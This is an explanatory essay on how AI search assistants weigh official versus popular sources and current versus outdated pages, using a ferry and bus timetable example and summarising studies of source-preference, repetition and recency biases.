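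The paper describes PageRank as measuring "human interest and attention", which is a fair description of popularity. The method also resembles what Wilson called the reputation rule, by which people already accepted as authorities can pass authority on to others. But Wilson's authorities are limited to certain subjects, while a link in PageRank passes on its score whatever the subject. Links from people who admire the encyclopedia's history articles can therefore raise the rank of its page on ferries.

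A measure of authority has to take into account the question as well as the source. The operator should rank above the encyclopedia for Sunday's sailing, but below it for the age of the lighthouse. A single score for each source cannot produce both rankings, even with better data on links.

Search engines also consider how well a page matches the query, which helps the operator's page rank when someone asks about ferries. But an old timetable can match as well as the current one. If a blog's outdated copy ties with the operator's page and the system multiplies the match score by PageRank, the blog in the five-page example ranks higher, 0.15 to 0.10.

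Researchers still use popularity as a stand-in for authority. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tests whether language models can perceive authority. It cites Wilson, but it scores 10,000 web domains by PageRank, and 22,000 basketball players, films and songs by the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page on them. A song with pages in sixty languages is famous, but it is hard to think of a question on which it would be an authoritative source.

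Popularity is a better stand-in for authority when the question is whether drinking water with meals interferes with digestion. Nobody sets the answer to that question, so expertise matters, and a famous clinic probably has more of it than a lifestyle blog. Bus times are different because the operator sets them. Language models may also confuse popularity with authority, since *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that they favour government sources but also more popular ones.

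Wilson thought that a work's popularity, even among experts, was a poor substitute for judgement. In an example that White (2019) discusses in *Patrick Wilson*, a man asks for the best books on Cretan history. Wilson argued that reporting which books the experts rate most highly is "not itself to evaluate the writing at all". White, a former student of Wilson's, finds this too strict. Two works that Wilson recommended now have about 3,000 and 4,000 citations on Google Scholar, which suggests that many scholars found them useful too.

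Two examples don't prove much, but White has a point about books, because many people who cite a book have read it and formed a view. Someone who links to a timetable probably hasn't checked it. Links also tend to stay in place after the timetable changes, and an old page has had longer to collect them.

An encyclopedia's reputation can also mislead. Wilson observed that encyclopedias often have "absolute" authority, which Rasoamampianina takes to mean that people consider a question settled once they find an answer there. Wikipedia's volunteers may compile an excellent list of candidates, but they don't decide who is on the ballot. In States United's main round of tests, Wikipedia accounted for 429 of the 3,481 links that the assistants cited (12.3%), and they relied on it most for questions about who was running for office.

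### The case against trusting official sources

Institutions make mistakes, and sometimes the people who control them falsify the record. Smith gives an example from East Germany, where between 1945 and 1949 the authorities painted over old titles in the land registers or removed the pages, then wrote in new titles. An assistant that treated those registers as final proof of ownership would have reported the results of the expropriation as fact. Smith's objection to Searle is that a person can count as the owner everywhere and still not be the owner. Searle's answer about the border seems to apply here too, since anyone who says the register is wrong is appealing to a standard that should prevail over it.

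Neglect is probably a much more common problem than falsification. States United concedes that state election sites vary in quality, and the expert-written Icelandic archive that Einarsson and colleagues studied was years out of date. It can also be unclear which institution to trust. Wilson noted that rival kinds of expertise often claim authority in the same area, and that outsiders have to choose between them.

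These are good reasons not to believe everything on an official site, but weaker reasons to stop giving it priority. An assistant that stopped would have to rely more on reputation, popularity and plausibility, none of which shows what the operator has decided. Blechinger's subject is QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers reject experts and institutions in general. They still accepted the authority of an anonymous source, "Q", without limit and on any subject. This case is very different from checking ferry times, but it suggests that general distrust doesn't protect against trusting the wrong source.

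It is better to treat an official source as authoritative only on certain questions. The ferry operator can settle when the last ferry is due to leave, but not whether its ferries are safe or usually on time. It has an interest in those answers, so passengers' records or a safety inspector may be more reliable. Similarly, the East German land register could settle who the registered owner was, but not who had a rightful claim to the land. An assistant can use the register to name the registered owner without implying anything about who had the rightful claim.

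An assistant can also defer to a source while leaving room for correction. If a court strikes down a deadline, the deadline changes, because the court has power over the body that set it. People without that power can still show that a page misreports what the body decided. If several passengers say there was no 17:45 ferry last Sunday, their reports don't change the timetable, but the assistant should look for a cancellation notice or suggest calling the operator.

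To judge whether a source is authoritative, an assistant has to know who sets the fact, which is often harder than finding an official-looking page. For example, a private company may run an island's ferry while a regional authority sets the timetable and the town council publishes a copy on a site that looks just as official. A resident probably knows which of the three to call, but the assistant has to find out, and the timetable may not name the body that set it.

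## How models weigh the source against the content

When a ferry operator's timetable and several blogs give different times for the last sailing, an assistant can judge each page by who published it or by how well the text fits the question. Early experiments suggested that models relied mostly on the text.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave language models yes-or-no questions on which real web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The model read one paragraph that supported yes and one that supported no, and had to answer from those two alone. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs and measured the change in win rates. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone, which people tend to look for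 in a credible page, had no effect or lowered win rates. Adding a line at the top that read "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, raised win rates a lot.

The models in this experiment, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now several generations old. The experiment also gave them no web addresses or publication dates, so they could not have favoured an official page unless its text revealed its source. The finding therefore applies to signs of reliability within a text and does not show how a model responds when it is given the source.

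### Putting a name above each claim

Schuster and colleagues showed models conflicting tables of facts, along with the source of each table. The facts concern fictional people, buildings, products and the like, so a model cannot already know the answer. They produced 7,440 pairs of tables that conflict on exactly one point by changing one detail at a time, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters. The sources were fictional newspapers, government agencies, social media accounts and private individuals, so a model could not have absorbed opinions about them, as it may have about a real newspaper.

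Each of 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, read a pair of tables and had to choose between answers A and B. Let $C$ be the prompt without any sources, and $C'$ the same prompt with a source named above each table. The model's preference for the source above table A is

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C).$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a 50% chance when neither table has a source. If the chance rises to 62% when a government agency appears above A and a social media account above B, the preference is 12 percentage points in the agency's favour. Subtracting the 50% removes any preference the model already had for that value. Many models also favour whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, so Schuster and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

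All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. Eleven of them ranked government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media accounts, and government agencies came first in the combined ranking. The models also favoured sources with larger circulations or follower counts, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect. The models therefore treat some sources as more credible than others, in a fairly conventional way.

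The experiment may exaggerate how much the source matters on the real web. Both values in a pair were equally plausible and both tables had the same format, so the model had little besides the source to base its choice on. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they answered without reasoning first. They also had to choose a value, although nothing in the tables could show which was right. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 11 models still produced the same ranking, but most seldom used it. One version of OLMo-2 gave that option a probability of 0.2% with or without the sources shown.

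A model's stated view of which sources are credible does not reliably predict its answers. Schuster and colleagues tested 195 combinations of model and source pair, and in 38 of them the model's stated preference significantly contradicted the one it showed when resolving a conflict between sources. Wan and colleagues had similarly found little relation between the paragraphs that models rated as convincing and the ones whose answers they adopted.

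### When two copies beat a better source

The ranking was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, and varied how many copies of the claim the model saw and how many accounts it came from. The baseline for the figures is one government table against one social media table.

| Copies of the social media claim | Accounts named | Average change in preference |
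|---|---|---|
| Two | One | 30.04 points |
| Two | Two | 33.90 points |
| One | Two | 6.17 points |

When the social media claim appeared twice, every model switched to it from the government's claim, even if both copies came from the same account. The models kept to the government's claim when the social media claim appeared only once, with two accounts named above it. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, because a second account adds some evidence if its owner found out separately, while a second copy from the same account adds none.

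Schuster and colleagues compare this repetition bias to the illusory truth effect in psychology. People rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it even once before, and this effect can outweigh what they know about the source. Models and people show a similar bias, but the causes may be quite different.

Knowing the right answer does not fully protect a model either. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times in a row. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. It fell much less in their main experiments, which used a single misleading input. All the questions were about facts that don't change over time, and a model's stored knowledge of a departure time would probably be weaker to begin with.

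### How much agreement should count

How much weight to give pages that agree depends on where their writers got the information. In a made-up example, a ferry operator's page lists the last ferry on Sundays at 17:45, three blogs list it at 18:30, and one of the two times must be right.

A page's likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the page is to list a time if that time is right than if it is wrong. Let the operator's page have a ratio of 19, as it would if such pages were right 95% of the time. It falls short of certainty because somebody may have forgotten to update the page. Let each blog have a ratio of 4, which corresponds to being right 80% of the time. If neither time was likelier to begin with and the blogs got their information separately, their ratios multiply:

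$$\text{odds of 18:30 against 17:45} = 4 \times 4 \times 4 : 19 = 64 : 19.$$

The blogs' combined evidence is stronger, so 18:30 has a 77% chance of being right. But if all three blogs copied one older page, they are all right or all wrong, so they count as one source. The odds for 18:30 then become 4 to 19, and 17:45 has an 83% chance of being right.

An assistant usually can't tell which of these situations it is in. Let $c$ be the chance that the three blogs share one origin. Their combined likelihood ratio is then

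$$\frac{(1-c)\times 0.8^3 + c\times 0.8}{(1-c)\times 0.2^3 + c\times 0.2},$$

which equals 64 when $c=0$ and 4 when $c=1$. It drops below 19 once $c$ passes about 11%. With these numbers, a fairly mild suspicion of copying is enough to put the operator's page back in front.

Copying is common enough to justify that suspicion. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many articles' near-copies were outside the sample. Most of the copies examined came from news agencies, syndication or papers with the same owner. The rate may be different for ferry blogs, but a blogger has even less reason than a reporter to check a timetable independently.

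Metales and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies of a report as further confirmation. They presented 80 false claims about invented people, backed by news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Without any report, no model accepted more than about 1%.

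It can be reasonable to believe three reports more readily than one, especially when nothing contradicts them. But when the prompt stated that all three were reprints of a single wire story, Llama 3.2 still accepted 74% of the claims and phi4 82%, which are not significant changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none. When a plain table listing the same wire-story number for every report replaced that statement, with no instruction about how to interpret it, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 1%. Acceptance fell from 100% to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 71% to 42% for Llama 3.2, but barely changed for phi4.

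Even Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on identical wording to recognise copying. It accepted 76% of the claims when three reports were identical, but all of them when the reports were worded differently. Different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting, because anyone can paraphrase. In a separate check, Metales and colleagues' text-matching software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. A blog that paraphrases an old timetable could therefore pass as a separate source, both to the model and to software meant to remove duplicates.

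The two studies disagree on whether repetition by a single source sways Llama 3.2. The model accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, yet this same small model was among the 13 that changed their answers to favor a claim repeated by a single account. In one test the model judged a lone claim true or false, and in the other it chose between two conflicting tables. The strength of repetition bias seems to depend considerably on the task, so the 30-point shift should not be treated as constant.

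### Teaching a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues added an instruction telling the models to identify which sources support each option, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This moved the models back towards their original ranking, but in most cases did not fully restore it.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, and kept a frozen copy of it as a teacher. The teacher saw each pair of conflicting tables once. The student, which started out identical, saw the same pair both with and without one of the tables repeated. Training then minimised

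$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(U)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(R)\big).$$

Here $t$ and $s$ are the answer probabilities of the teacher and student, $U$ is the prompt without repetition, and $R$ is the prompt with it. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The second term matters most because it trains the student to answer a repeated prompt as if nothing had been repeated. The first term keeps the student's other answers from changing.

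The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts. When a claim from a government agency conflicted with a claim with no source, the trained model, given a prompt about credibility, showed a repetition effect of 9.55 points instead of 45.9, a reduction of 79.2%. It kept 72.5% of its preference for the government agency, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

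This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model on tidy tables. Gemma-3-4B initially favoured the government over social media by only 3.4 points, so there was little of that preference to preserve. The method also teaches the model to discount repeated content without teaching it to check where the content came from. If three passengers separately report that no 17:45 ferry ran last Sunday, a model trained this way might treat their reports as one claim repeated three times and give them too little weight.

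### Judging a site by its address

On the web, a source's label is usually an address rather than a name such as "Civil Registry", so the model has to know what kind of site the address belongs to. Yao and colleagues measured this by asking five open-weight models to score web domains from 0 to 9 for authority. They compared the scores with Google's old public PageRank ratings, so a model did well if it ranked heavily linked sites highest.

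The largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored ten domains at a time from their names alone. Its scores had a rank correlation of 74.4 with PageRank, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Adding text from each site lowered the correlation to 63.1. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, adding the text lowered it from 67.1 to 29.3.

Yao and colleagues suggest that authority differs from style or fluency, and that ten texts at once dilute the model's attention. The second explanation looks stronger for Qwen3-32B. When it scored domains one at a time, adding text made almost no difference (73.7 without, 73.6 with), so the problem seems to be clutter more than persuasive prose. Text could also help. For pairs of sites with similar PageRank, Qwen3-32B picked the higher-ranked one 37% of the time from the names, which is below chance, and 73% of the time with the text.

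All these figures rely on PageRank, which is an imperfect measure of authority. Qwen3-32B gave the education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, a 9, although its PageRank was 2. This counts as a large error on the benchmark, but Yao and colleagues consider the rating correct, since a local government site can be the definitive source even when few pages link to it. The model also gave a 6 to Baidu Tieba, a discussion forum with a PageRank of 0, probably because the forum is famous. The correlation of 74.4 doesn't separate recognizing official sources from favoring famous ones, and only the former would help a person looking for an official deadline.

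Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each from a mix of sites with high and low PageRank. With all ten pages in the prompt, the five models answered between 51% and 58% of the questions correctly, while guessing would score about 50%. They then had each model score the pages first and answer from only the best ones. Every model answered more accurately when it chose pages by the authority of their web addresses than when it chose them by relevance or usefulness.

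Qwen3-14B got 58% right when given all ten pages, 52% when given only the page it scored as most relevant, and 77% when given only the page whose address it scored as most authoritative. The ten-page prompt already showed each page's address beside its text, but the model made little use of the addresses until it was asked to score them in a separate step. A shorter prompt can't explain the gain, because the prompt with only the most relevant page was just as short.

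These questions favour the method. Yao and colleagues chose subjects where poor sites often give plausible wrong answers. Most of the questions also call for expert knowledge, such as whether vitamin D prevents heart disease, so a site's general reputation is a reasonable guide. If the question were when the last ferry leaves, the same filter might keep a famous travel site and discard the ferry operator's own. The set is also small, at 120 questions.

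### The same item under another name

A preference for certain sources can also lead a model to pass over better content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news stories, research papers and product listings that had essentially the same content but different source names. The larger models in particular strongly preferred certain sources, and mostly the same ones.

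Some of these preferences fit the subject. This makes them closer to a judgment of real authority, because a source's authority depends on the question. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the one labelled as from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time if the topic was health, but 19% if it was computer vision.

Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% of the time when it was identified by its X handle. Models also responded differently to "established in" a given year than to the equivalent age in years. A model that doesn't recognise two names as the same organisation could easily miss that an unfamiliar address belongs to the transit agency.

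Khan and colleagues also tested models on real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article on each event from the left, the centre and the right. Swapping the source labels between articles changed which ones the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. A concrete instruction worked better in another test, about sellers on Amazon. When told to put price first, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%.

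*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) moved the question to live web search. Twelve models, several of them from 2026, acted as agents looking for products, hotels and papers for users. The researchers first identified which sites each model tended to favour or avoid among items that met the same requirements. They then compared pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer, counting only cases where the agent selected just one of the two. Agents picked the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. They did so 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the better item came from the favoured site and the worse one from the disfavoured site.

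An AI judge decided which requirements each item met, using only its title and a short extract, so some "worse" items may have had merits that the extract left out. But the judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, and a few misjudged hotels could not explain the gap between 68% and 2%.

Missing information strengthened the agents' preference for certain shops. If a user set a price limit and the listing showed no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by reasoning that it usually has low prices. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both listings, the preference weakened in all five models they tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that a shop's address is unrelated to its prices had almost no effect, but telling them that the other shop is usually cheap did. An assistant could fill gaps in a practical answer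 in the same way, for example by assuming that an undated fee on a well-known university's site is current.

These habits may come from training. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products under invented shop names, and gave one name to the better product in 80% of pairs. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when the products were equally good. They had learned to use the name as a shortcut, which is often useful but makes a model less likely to check whether a given page has the right answer.

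### Recognising the better source without using it

The experiments so far don't show whether a model that chooses badly failed to identify the better source, or identified it but based its choice on something else. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested these explanations separately, using 500 scenarios in which two sources conflict and the prompt gives each one's record of past accuracy. The model had to identify the source with the better record in one request and choose which claim to support in another. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed. They also varied whether several reports relied on separate evidence or repeated the same evidence.

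| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice when records swapped | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

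All six models could nearly always tell which source had the better record, but they differed in how much they relied on it. GPT-6 Sol followed the record every time, Qwen3.8-27B ignored it, and GPT-5.4 responded mainly to whether the evidence was independent. GPT-6 Sol's figure for independence was near zero, perhaps partly because the record had already decided most of its choices, leaving little for anything else to change.

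A bigger number is not always better, because most of these conflicts have no correct answer. A model may be right to side with a source that has a slightly worse record but much better evidence. But there is no obvious good reason for models to weigh the same facts so differently, or to give a known difference in reliability no weight at all. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, a 2026 audit, found a similar spread among models that were told how often a misleading source was right. Raising the stated reliability from 20% to 90% increased Gemma's rate of deferring to the wrong answer from 1.3% to 58.6%, but left Qwen's at around 26% or 27%.

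Zhang and colleagues also found that adding an explicit principle for how to weigh evidence raised the influence of the source's record by 39 and 47 points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, though a smaller model showed no comparable response. This fits a loose pattern in the other studies, where giving a model something specific to go by worked better than telling it to disregard something, which mostly failed.

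Models, then, mainly fail to make consistent use of what they already recognise about sources. However, most of these tests concern a source's reputation or past accuracy, not whether it has the authority to settle a question. The preference for medical journals on medical topics is closer to a judgement about authority, but it still concerns expertise.

Schuster and colleagues' dataset of fictional people could provide a stricter test because it includes both marital status and hair colour. A civil registry keeps official records of marital status but has no special authority on hair colour. A model that takes authority into account should therefore favour the registry strongly on marital status and much less on hair colour. The published averages combine the two, so they don't show whether any of the 13 models does this.

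## Why outdated information is presented as current

An assistant can consult the right authority and still give an outdated answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which could search the web, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked it whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model limited its search to PayPal's own website, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, with a link to an article on the site. Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March. PayPal's website is an authoritative source on who runs the company, but the article was out of date.

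### Dates of pages and dates of facts

A web page may carry a publication date, when it first appeared, and a last-modified date, when a person or software last changed it. Both dates describe the page, and they can be quite different from the validity interval, the span of time during which a fact holds. For example, a page published in March can announce a fee that starts in September, and an article published this morning can quote a fee that ended last year.

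One page can also contain facts that stay valid for different lengths of time, such as departure times that lapse in September and a phone number that has stayed the same for twenty years. *NuggetIndex* (2026) therefore argues that a document's timestamp cannot establish whether its facts are still valid, and that a system has to record validity for each fact separately.

Suppose an assistant has found several statements $s_1, s_2, \dots$ about the same thing, and each $s_i$ holds on an interval $I_i$. If the person needs the fact at time $t$, the rule is

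$$\text{use the } s_i \text{ for which } t \in I_i.$$

Here $t$ is the time when the person will act on the answer, which may differ from the day they ask and from any date on a page. The rule depends on whether the statement is true at $t$ (currency), not on how recently a page was published or changed (recency).

### A timetable changeover

Suppose a transit agency's winter bus schedule runs to 11 April 2026 and its spring schedule starts on 12 April. The agency posted the winter page in December and the spring page on 29 March, so both are online on Tuesday, 7 April. The winter page lists the first weekday bus at 6:50 and the spring page at 6:42. In Winnipeg, the outgoing and incoming schedules are similarly both online for two weeks every season.

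An assistant can take a shortcut by trusting either the newest page or the schedule now in force. The table shows the answer each shortcut gives a rider who asks on 7 April.

| Rule | Trip that day (correct: 6:50) | Trip on Monday, 13 April (correct: 6:42) |
|---|---|---|
| Newest page | 6:42 | 6:42 |
| Schedule now in force | 6:50 | 6:50 |
| Newest page, if somebody has just republished the winter timetable | 6:50 | 6:50 |
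| Interval that contains the day of travel | 6:50 | 6:42 |

Each shortcut fails on one of the two trips, but the consequences differ. A rider who trusts 6:42 on 7 April waits eight extra minutes, while one who trusts 6:50 on 13 April misses the bus.

In the third row, a blogger has copied the winter table into a new post, or the agency has made a small correction to its own winter page. That page now has the newest date. It gives the right time on 7 April by accident, but from 12 April it gives the wrong time every weekday until a newer page appears. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites web studies from 2004 and 2009 to support the point that most page updates are minor edits, which can reset the displayed date without changing the substance.

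The interval rule may match more than one timetable, or none. On a public holiday, the weekday timetable and a holiday notice may both cover the day of travel, and the assistant should use the one with the narrower interval. If a rider asks in April about a trip in October, no published timetable may cover the trip yet, and the assistant should say that the schedule isn't out.

Timing also affects how to judge a mistake. Somebody who asked on 20 March about 13 April could only have got the winter time, because the spring page did not exist yet. Database designers deal with this by keeping two records of time. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a retrieval system that stores when a fact was true and, separately, when the system added it and when it stopped treating it as true. With both records, an operator can tell an assistant that answered before the spring schedule came out from one that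 had the schedule but did not use it.

### When nobody has written down the end date

The winter page in this example had an end date. Many pages state only a start date, such as "effective December 14", often because the agency has not yet decided when the next schedule begins. Each schedule then ends the day before the next one starts. An assistant that retrieved only a winter page of this kind cannot work out its end date, because the start date of the next schedule is on the spring page. The system in *post-graph-rag* treats a missing validity period as a sign only that nobody stated one. An assistant that reads it as "still in force" has made the hidden claim of currency described earlier.

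Without an end date, the assistant has to estimate. If a fact changes at random, on average once every $T$ months, the chance that a statement still holds after $a$ months is

$$P(\text{still true}) = e^{-a/T}.$$

A five-month-old page has a 29% chance of being current if the facts on it change every four months on average, and an 81% chance if they change every two years. How much to trust a page of a given age therefore depends heavily on its subject. These estimates are too high for seasonal timetables, which change on set dates, so a page that has been reliable for four months can become useless overnight.

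Models are not very good at judging how fast facts change. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. They asked six open-weight models to pick the class. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did best after seeing a few worked examples, choosing the right class 52% of the time and coming within one class 79% of the time.

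For 1,121 of the questions, how often the answer changes depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and stays the same between them. Practical questions are often like this. Whether a road is open may stay the same for months and then change hourly in a snowstorm. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma such questions in two different contexts. It was right 47% of the time in the first and 45% in the second, but right in both only 15% of the time. If the two results were unrelated, it would be right in both about 21% of the time, so the model seems to give the same rate of change for a question even when the context changes.

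These scores measure agreement with another model, because Llama 3.3 produced the labels by voting 13 times on each question. Graduate students checked 240 of them and agreed with the label 76% of the time, so some of the answers counted as Gemma's errors may be errors in Llama's labels. Still, if a model often can't tell whether something changes monthly or yearly, a page's age does little to help it judge whether the page is outdated.

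### How models respond to a date on a page

Since intervals are usually missing, the page's date is often a system's only clue to time. Models respond to this date even when it is false. Fang and colleagues studied rerankers, models that reorder search results before the assistant reads them. For each query, they added made-up publication dates to 100 ranked passages. They dated the last passage 2025 and each passage above it one year earlier, so the top passage was dated 1926. All seven models moved passages with newer dates upwards. The average date of the top ten rose by between 0.8 and 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

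In a second test, Fang and colleagues asked four models to choose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The models changed their choice in 9% to 25% of pairs, depending on the model.

The design probably overstates the bias. The top ten began with the oldest dates possible, so even a random reshuffle would make them newer on average. In the second test, any change of choice counted as a preference for the newer date, but adding a line of text could by itself change some close choices. Giving both passages the same date would have shown how often that happens. The models are also old by now, and the newest is from 2024.

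More recent evidence, though, suggests that models rely on timestamps. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the page with the right answer together with outdated pages. When they swapped the timestamps but left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points.

Preferring recent pages is often useful, but tests may overstate how well it works. Hu and colleagues examined two earlier benchmarks and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one. A system could do well on these benchmarks by always choosing the newest document, but that approach fails for the trip on 7 April.

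### What one outdated page does to an answer

FreshQA, a set of 600 questions written by hand, was one of the early tests of up-to-date answers and is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-5.4 with web search correctly answered 86% of the FreshQA questions that Hu and colleagues selected for their fast-changing answers. The answer keys of such tests also become outdated. Of the mistakes Hu and colleagues found in the keys of FreshQA and two other benchmarks, 76% were answers that had changed since they were recorded.

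FreshQA does not record the old answer, so it can't easily show whether a model gave an outdated answer or some other wrong one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a much larger benchmark that records both the current and the outdated answer to each question. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, used software to find sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model write a question for each change, which produced 96,124 questions. The benchmark's mock search engine held 219,463 documents, with old and new versions of the same articles.

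The search engine could not distinguish current from outdated versions by their wording. The top five results contained a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%. When Ouyang and colleagues ranked older documents lower, outdated answers appeared for only 50% of questions, but current answers also fell, to 70%. Presumably some correct pages had not needed an edit for a while, so they were ranked lower too.

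They also tested what happens after retrieval. Each model received one passage with the current answer and six others. In one condition, all six were on a related subject but contained no answer. In the other, one of the six was an outdated passage that supported the old answer. A retrieved document that supports a wrong answer is called a distractor.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
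|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 79.8% | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 70.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 54.3% | 4.6% | 20.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model declined to answer. A single outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers in all three models, even though the right answer was also in the prompt. The prompt included the current date, each document's last-modified date, and an instruction to prefer the most current information.

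How the models used those dates depended on the order of the passages. Given only the current passage and the outdated one, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the current passage came first and 75% when it came second. Qwen was right 42% of the time when the current passage came first and 70% when it came second, so no single order would be best for both models.

The models tended to repeat an outdated passage with confidence when the search returned only that passage, but more often responded with some form of "I don't know" when it returned neither the outdated nor the current version. An old page can therefore be worse than no page for a practical query, because a student who gets no answer will probably look elsewhere.

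These models date from 2024, and newer ones handle old pages better. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini answered 71% of questions correctly when given only the right evidence and 65% when outdated documents surrounded that evidence. This is a much smaller loss, although other kinds of misleading page lowered its accuracy more. The questions differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that their outdated documents were earlier versions of the same article, which made them unusually similar to the current ones, whereas old information on the web comes from many places. HoH therefore represents the web in general poorly, but it represents regularly revised pages, such as a seasonal timetable, fairly well.

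### Where the old answers come from

Old text accumulates. Each change to a schedule adds one outdated version, but there is still only one current version. If every version had the same number of copies online, only one copy in eleven would be current after ten changes.

The text that models learn from is similarly weighted towards the past. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose data runs to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. People still wrote about 2008 in later years, so the counts do not show when the pages were written, but they do suggest that most of the text can be many years older than the cutoff.

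Live search results are less one-sided. Walters and colleagues collected ten search results for each of 223 facts that had changed since early 2026, and found that the snippets (the short extracts shown with each result) usually contained the current answer but often contained the old one too. For athletes who had changed clubs, the snippets contained the new club in 72% of cases and the old one in 70%. For company finances, they contained the current value in 90% of cases and the old one in 44%.

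Across seven model set-ups, answers based on snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. In OpenAI's own search, Luna opened no page in 54% of cases. This comparison does not prove that reading helps, because weaker models also tended to open fewer pages. Walters and colleagues tested the effect more directly by putting an athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt. Gemma 4, a newer Google model, endorsed the athlete's former club as current in 14 of 50 cases when it had to search, but in none when it was given the page. For Qwen3-8B, providing the page only reduced these errors from 16 of 49 cases to 8 of 49.

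A model may give an outdated answer even when given the right page, because its stored knowledge favours the old answer. Walters and colleagues looked for signs of this inside three models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer each layer favours. When Qwen3-8B failed, its upper layers favoured the new club at first, but the last few favoured the old one. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to change its final answer. However, the prompt in this test also contained a line asserting the old club, so that line may have influenced the model as well as its training.

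The model may also treat the wrong year as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues had models continue phrases like "In 2021 there", and noted whether the next word was in the past tense, like "was", or the present or future, like "will". The year at which a model switches tense shows roughly what it treats as the present. Across 13 models not yet trained as assistants, the switch came within about ten months of the end of the training data on average.

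Putting the date in the prompt only partly corrects this. A small version of OLMo 2, trained to use such a date, named the year it had been given in 94.6% of 351 trials, but its verb tenses switched at that year in only 1.7%. Some larger models did better, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 53%. A model can therefore state the right year and still treat an earlier one as the present. This mismatch is a possible cause of outdated answers, but the experiment measured verb tenses rather than answers to practical questions, so it doesn't show how many outdated answers the mismatch explains.

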